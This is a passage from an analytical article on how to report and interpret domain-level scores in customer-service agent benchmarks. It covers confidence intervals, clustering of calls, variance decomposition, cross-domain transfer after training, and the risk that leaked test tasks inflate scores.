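That is a good reason to publish scores by domain, but the paper reports only scores pooled over the whole benchmark. A bank can't tell from them whether Doubao, which came first overall, also did well on finance calls. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their predefined scenarios may limit how well the results generalize to new domains.

The boundaries between domains are also debatable. The customer-service domain includes a satisfaction survey for a telecom provider and a call promoting system upgrades to companies, although research and sales have their own domains. An agent that did well on both the upgrade call and the sales calls would have shown little ability to move between domains.

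Scores for each domain or sub-scenario would be imprecise. If an agent passes a share *p* of *n* independent episodes, the 95% Wilson interval for its true pass rate is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

Unlike the simpler formula based on the standard error, it works reasonably well for small samples. For a pass rate of 80%, it gives these ranges:

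| Episodes | Part of VoiceAgentEval with that many | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | One sub-scenario | 38% to 96% |
| 25 | One domain | 61% to 91% |
| 150 | The whole benchmark | 73% to 86% |

An agent that passes four calls out of five could therefore still fail most of its calls in the long run. VoiceAgentEval uses graded scores, which usually vary less than pass/fail results. But if those scores varied from call to call with a standard deviation of 0.10, an average over five calls would still have a standard error of 0.045, which is more than the gap between the first and seventh models in the overall ranking.

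### Calls that share a script

These intervals understate the true uncertainty because the calls aren't independent. All five calls in a sub-scenario use the same company procedure and checklist, and the customers share a background and differ mainly in personality type. If the agent misreads an ambiguous step in the procedure, it may fail all five calls.

Statisticians allow for this with the design effect,

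*D* = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of calls in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between the results of two calls in the same group. Dividing the number of calls by *D* gives the number of independent calls that would be equally informative. If *ρ* were 0.3, VoiceAgentEval's 150 calls would be worth about 68, and the interval for an 80% pass rate would widen from 73–86% to 69–88%. If all five calls always had the same result, the 150 would be worth only 30, and the interval would be 63–90%.

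Readers can't estimate *ρ* without results for individual calls. The sub-scenarios may also resemble each other, because all 30 personas are based on five real dialogues. The rewriting for different lines of business may have removed much of that similarity, but any that remains would further reduce the amount of independent evidence.

### Large gaps between domains

Thinkingbox has about 100 tasks in each of its five domains and 20 attempts at each task, so its domain scores are much more precise. The table shows the average success rate of a single attempt for five of the models that Li and colleagues tested.

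| Model | Retail | Car insurance | Hotel booking | Bank IT support | Consulting support | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.7% | 65.8% | 50.0% | 70.6% | 66.2% | 66.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.3% | 62.7% | 68.1% | 65.3% | 54.6% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 59.1% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 82.2% | 50.8% | 61.8% | 41.4% | 51.6% | 57.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.6% | 8.3% | 21.1% | 35.7% | 27.8% | 32.1% |

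Opus 4.6 did slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol in retail but almost always failed in car insurance. A heatmap in the same paper gives different figures for Opus 4.6, 74.9% in retail and 14.7% in insurance, which may come from a different run. In both sets of figures, Opus 4.6 scored about 60 points lower in insurance than in retail.

Different models also lead different domains. Kimi-K3 is ahead in retail, GPT-5.4 in hotel booking and Opus 5 in the other three. Some of these leads are too small to mean much. Kimi-K3's lead over Opus 5 in retail is 1.5 points, with a standard error of almost five. But GPT-5.4's 18-point lead over Opus 5 in hotel booking is more than three standard errors, so their nearly equal totals would mislead a hotel company choosing between the two.

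Retail was the easiest domain on average and car insurance the hardest. Li and colleagues suggest this is because models have seen more online shopping than insurance work. Task length doesn't explain the gap, since retail tasks take 4.4 actions on average and insurance tasks 4.7. But the insurance policy document is more than twice as long as the retail one, which may also contribute to the gap.

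Five domains are too few to predict a sixth. If the scores were a random sample from a bell-shaped distribution with mean *x̄* and standard deviation *s*, the 95% prediction interval for one more domain would be

*x̄* ± 2.78 × *s* × √(1 + 1/5).

For GPT-5.4, whose scores vary relatively little, the interval runs from 41% to 90%. For Opus 4.6 it covers everything from 0% to 100%.

Each Thinkingbox domain consists of one invented company with one policy, so Kimi's 82% in retail is its score at a fictional shop, TechHome Direct. Kimi might score differently at another retailer, and stricter refund rules could make the tasks much harder.

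### Close totals in CRM-Agent-Bench

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 systems on 555 customer-service and sales tasks in nine domains. As in Thinkingbox, an episode passes only if it meets every condition set for the task. The eight best systems scored between 80.7% and 83.6%, and three of them tied. With 555 tasks, each of these scores has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the order within the group is mostly uncertain.

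The domain scores differ much more. The 16 systems averaged 90.2% on onboarding and 77.2% on travel, but only 56.4% on customer support. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash came first overall but was the outright leader only in retail. Muse Glimmer 30B, a small open model that came 12th overall, did best on customer support. It passed 85 of the 125 support tasks and Gemini passed 79, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In retail, Gemini passed 87 of 95 tasks and Muse Glimmer passed 68, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

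A low domain score may reflect the kinds of task in the domain rather than the line of business. Systems passed 66.8% of their attempts at tasks that forbid particular actions, disclosures or changes to records, and 82.1% of their attempts at other tasks. If customer support contains more tasks with such restrictions, part of its difficulty comes from them.

Results from small domains need special caution. GPT-5.6 Sol passed all 18 sales tasks, but a true pass rate of 83% would still fall just inside the Wilson interval for that result.

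Banerjee and colleagues also ran the whole benchmark three times. Gemini came first each time, and the rank correlations between runs ranged from 0.87 to 0.93. The ranking is therefore fairly stable when the same systems repeat the same tasks, but new tasks could still change it.

### A procedure for analyzing the results

Testers can make domain results much more informative without running a single extra episode, although the last step below requires planning before the test.

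1. Publish the score, the number of tasks and the interval for every domain, and point out the worst one. Among the 14 models that Li and colleagues tested without further training and reported by domain, Opus 5 is first by overall score but fourth by worst domain, behind GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The lowest of several scores is partly bad luck, so it will often rise in a retest.

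2. State whether tasks or domains count equally. In CRM-Agent-Bench every task counts equally, which gives customer support 23% of the total. If every domain counted equally, its share would be 11%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would overtake Opus 5 for second place. Each sales task would then count about seven times as much as each support task. *FinRiskAtlas* (2026), a benchmark for financial risk review, gives its 42 families of knowledge tasks equal weight so that the largest don't dominate. A company choosing an agent should use its own mix of calls.

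3. Resample whole groups to calculate the uncertainty. Li and colleagues draw 507 tasks at random from their 507, allowing repeats, and keep all 20 attempts at each task they draw. They recalculate the average, repeat the process many times and take the middle 95% of the results. For a claim about new sub-scenarios, testers should draw whole sub-scenarios with all their calls. With only six domains this method becomes unreliable for new domains, and it is better to show all six scores.

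4. Compare models on the same tasks. If two models find the same tasks hard, taking the difference task by task removes much of the noise. The difference between Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 has a standard error of about 2.5 points if their results are treated as unrelated. It would be about 1.8 if their success rates on individual tasks had a correlation of 0.5.

5. Test whether the ranking really changes between domains. It is not enough for one model to be ahead in one domain and behind in another, because small leads switch by chance. Opus 5 leads GPT-5.4 by 11.6 points in consulting support and trails it by 18.2 in hotel booking. The difference between those gaps is 29.8 points, with a standard error of about eight, so it is probably real even though these are the two most extreme domains.

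6. Divide the variance among model, domain, task, customer and repeat to find out what a larger test should include more of.

7. Keep some domains away from everyone who builds or tunes the agents.

### Dividing the variance

Educational testers face a similar problem when a student's mark depends on which questions came up and who graded the answers. Their method, generalizability theory, estimates how much each of these factors contributes to the variation in scores.

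A domain that is equally hard for every model doesn't distort a comparison between models. A domain that suits one model unusually well does, and so does a sub-scenario or customer that suits it. If a benchmark has *D* domains, *S* sub-scenarios per domain, *C* customers per sub-scenario and *R* repeats per customer, the error variance of a model's average is

*σ*²(domain)/*D* + *σ*²(sub-scenario)/*DS* + *σ*²(customer)/*DSC* + *σ*²(repeat)/*DSCR*,

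where the first three variances measure how much the model's advantage over other models changes from one domain, sub-scenario or customer to another.

Suppose the four standard deviations are 6, 8, 10 and 35 points. A test with VoiceAgentEval's grid and one call per customer would then have a standard error of 4.1 points. Making ten calls per customer would reduce it to 3.1 but require 1,500 calls. Doubling the number of domains instead, still with one call per customer, would reduce it to 2.9 with only 300 calls, because new domains shrink all four terms, including the three that repeat calls leave unchanged.

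Thinkingbox's published results allow a simpler calculation for one model at a time. Let *V*ₜ be the variance between tasks and *V*ᵣ the variance between attempts at the same task. For a model with pass rate *p* and standard error *SE*,

*V*ₜ + *V*ᵣ = *p*(1 − *p*)

*V*ₜ + *V*ᵣ/20 ≈ 507 × *SE*².

For Opus 5 the right-hand sides are 0.223 and 0.182, so *V*ᵣ is about 0.043 and *V*ₜ about 0.180. The domain scores show how much of *V*ₜ lies between domains, and the table gives rough shares of the total variance.

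| Model | Between domains | Between tasks in a domain | Between attempts at a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 4% | 77% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2% | 53% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 55% | 27% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1% | 46% | 53% |

Opus 5 tends to pass or fail a given task consistently, so its 10,140 conversations give an average about as precise as 620 conversations on separate tasks would. Qwen's results vary more between attempts at the same task, so its 10,140 conversations are equivalent to about 1,000 on separate tasks.

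Domain differences account for what look like small shares of the variance because individual pass/fail results vary so much. Opus 5's domain scores typically lie about nine points from its average, although domain accounts for only 4% of the variance in its results. For Opus 4.6, domain accounts for 18% of the variance, and the typical distance is about 20 points.

The split can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the customer, since each Thinkingbox task has only one customer. To separate them, testers would have to give the same task to several customers, as VoiceAgentEval does, and publish the result of each call.

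### A bank with 698 documents

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added a banking domain to the τ-bench family in which the agent has to find the rules itself, whereas most benchmarks give them to the agent at the start. The fictional bank has 698 documents about its products and procedures, and a task requires about 19 of them on average. The documents also mention 51 tools that the agent can't use until it has found their names. Because the bank is fictional, a model can't have learned its fees or rules from real banks' websites.

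In one of the 97 tasks, the customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise her credit limit. The bank automatically rejects requests for a higher limit while a dispute is pending, so an agent that handles her requests in the order she makes them can fail.

In March 2026, the best agent, running on GPT-5.2, succeeded on 25.5% of its attempts. To measure how much of the difficulty came from searching, the researchers gave agents exactly the documents they needed. The best score rose only to 39.7%, by Claude Opus 4.5. Without any documents, agents averaged about 2%. Agents therefore needed the documents, but often misapplied the rules even when they had them.

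Scores have since doubled. Barres (2026), one of the researchers, reported a best score of 37.4% in May. In Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a later ranking by an independent tester, Qwen3.8 Max leads with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. These three are effectively tied because the gap between first and third is less than one task out of 97. Better models probably explain much of the rise, but differences in setup may have contributed, and developers have had access to the tasks since March.

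In *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), AI coding agents build customer-service agents. The agents they built averaged 5.9% in banking, much lower than in the older τ-bench domains of retail (72.8%), airline (55.9%) and telecoms (48.2%).

Researchers can't attribute the whole gap to unfamiliarity, because τ-Banking also has a much larger set of rules than the other domains. The same study counted 2,969 separate facts in the banking documents and between 85 and 155 in each of the other domains. To isolate the effect of unfamiliarity, researchers would need a new domain with about as many rules, and tasks about as long, as a familiar one.

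### Training on the benchmark's own domains

Developers can also raise a domain score by training on similar tasks. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on 187 Thinkingbox tasks that don't appear in the test. Its success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, slightly above GPT-6 Astra's 58.3%. It improved in all five domains, by 4 to 15 points. Because the training used the same environment as the test, the result is good evidence that the model can handle new tasks of a kind it has practiced, but not that a 27-billion-parameter model would match Astra at a company it had never encountered.

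In *CAST*, Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested transfer across domains by training two small Qwen3 models only on τ-bench's retail tasks and then evaluating them in three other domains. A second model had checked each action in the training examples.

| Domain | 4B model before | 4B model after | 8B model before | 8B model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail (trained) | 7.2% | 26.1% | 14.1% | 30.0% |
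| Airline | 32.5% | 19.0% | 13.5% | 9.5% |
| Telecoms | 25.0% | 26.4% | 31.9% | 30.6% |
| Telehealth | 22.5% | 33.8% | 32.5% | 37.5% |

Both models improved greatly in retail, but their average change over the other three domains was almost zero. When a trained critic also checked each action during the test, the average gain outside retail was about three points. The telecoms and telehealth results are imprecise because those domains have only 18 and 20 tasks.

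The 4B model's airline score may have dropped because training made the model more willing to act, rather than because it lost skill. Before training, it scored 32.5% in airline and 7.2% in retail, close to the 38% and 6% that an agent gets by sending empty replies. It may have passed many airline tasks only because it changed nothing, then failed some of them after training because it tried to act.

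Companies often want an agent trained for their own domain. A retailer doesn't need its agent to book flights, and training on retail tasks may well help the agent serve the retailer's customers. The improved score becomes a problem when someone uses it to argue that the agent is better in general, or compares it with the scores of agents that had no such training.

Using the test tasks themselves is harder to defend. In December 2025, Princeton HAL removed one type of agent from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the agent's file of worked examples included tasks from the test.

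An experiment on τ-Banking indicates how much earlier exposure to a benchmark's tasks and answers can raise scores. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave agents a memory and let them attempt every task four times. After a failed attempt, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule for itself. Claude Sonnet 5's average success rate was 24.8% without the memory and 39.7% with it. Agents with a memory did no better than agents without one on the first attempt, so the gain came from repeated attempts at the same tasks. The researchers were studying how agents learn from feedback and disclosed the repetition, but a developer who trained on the published answers could get a similar increase without improving on new requests.

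The rules Sonnet had written also helped another model, raising Mistral Large's success rate by 22 points. Leaked solutions can therefore raise the score of a model that had not attempted the tasks before.

To estimate performance in a new domain, developers can omit one domain, train and tune the agent on the rest, and test it on the omitted domain. With VoiceAgentEval's grid, they could do this six times, omitting a different domain each time. They also need to keep the omitted domain out of prompt writing, since a prompt revised after reading failed finance calls is already adapted to finance. Published domains may also be in a model's original training data, so at least one should stay private. Even a private domain stops being a fair test once developers use its scores to choose between versions of their agent.
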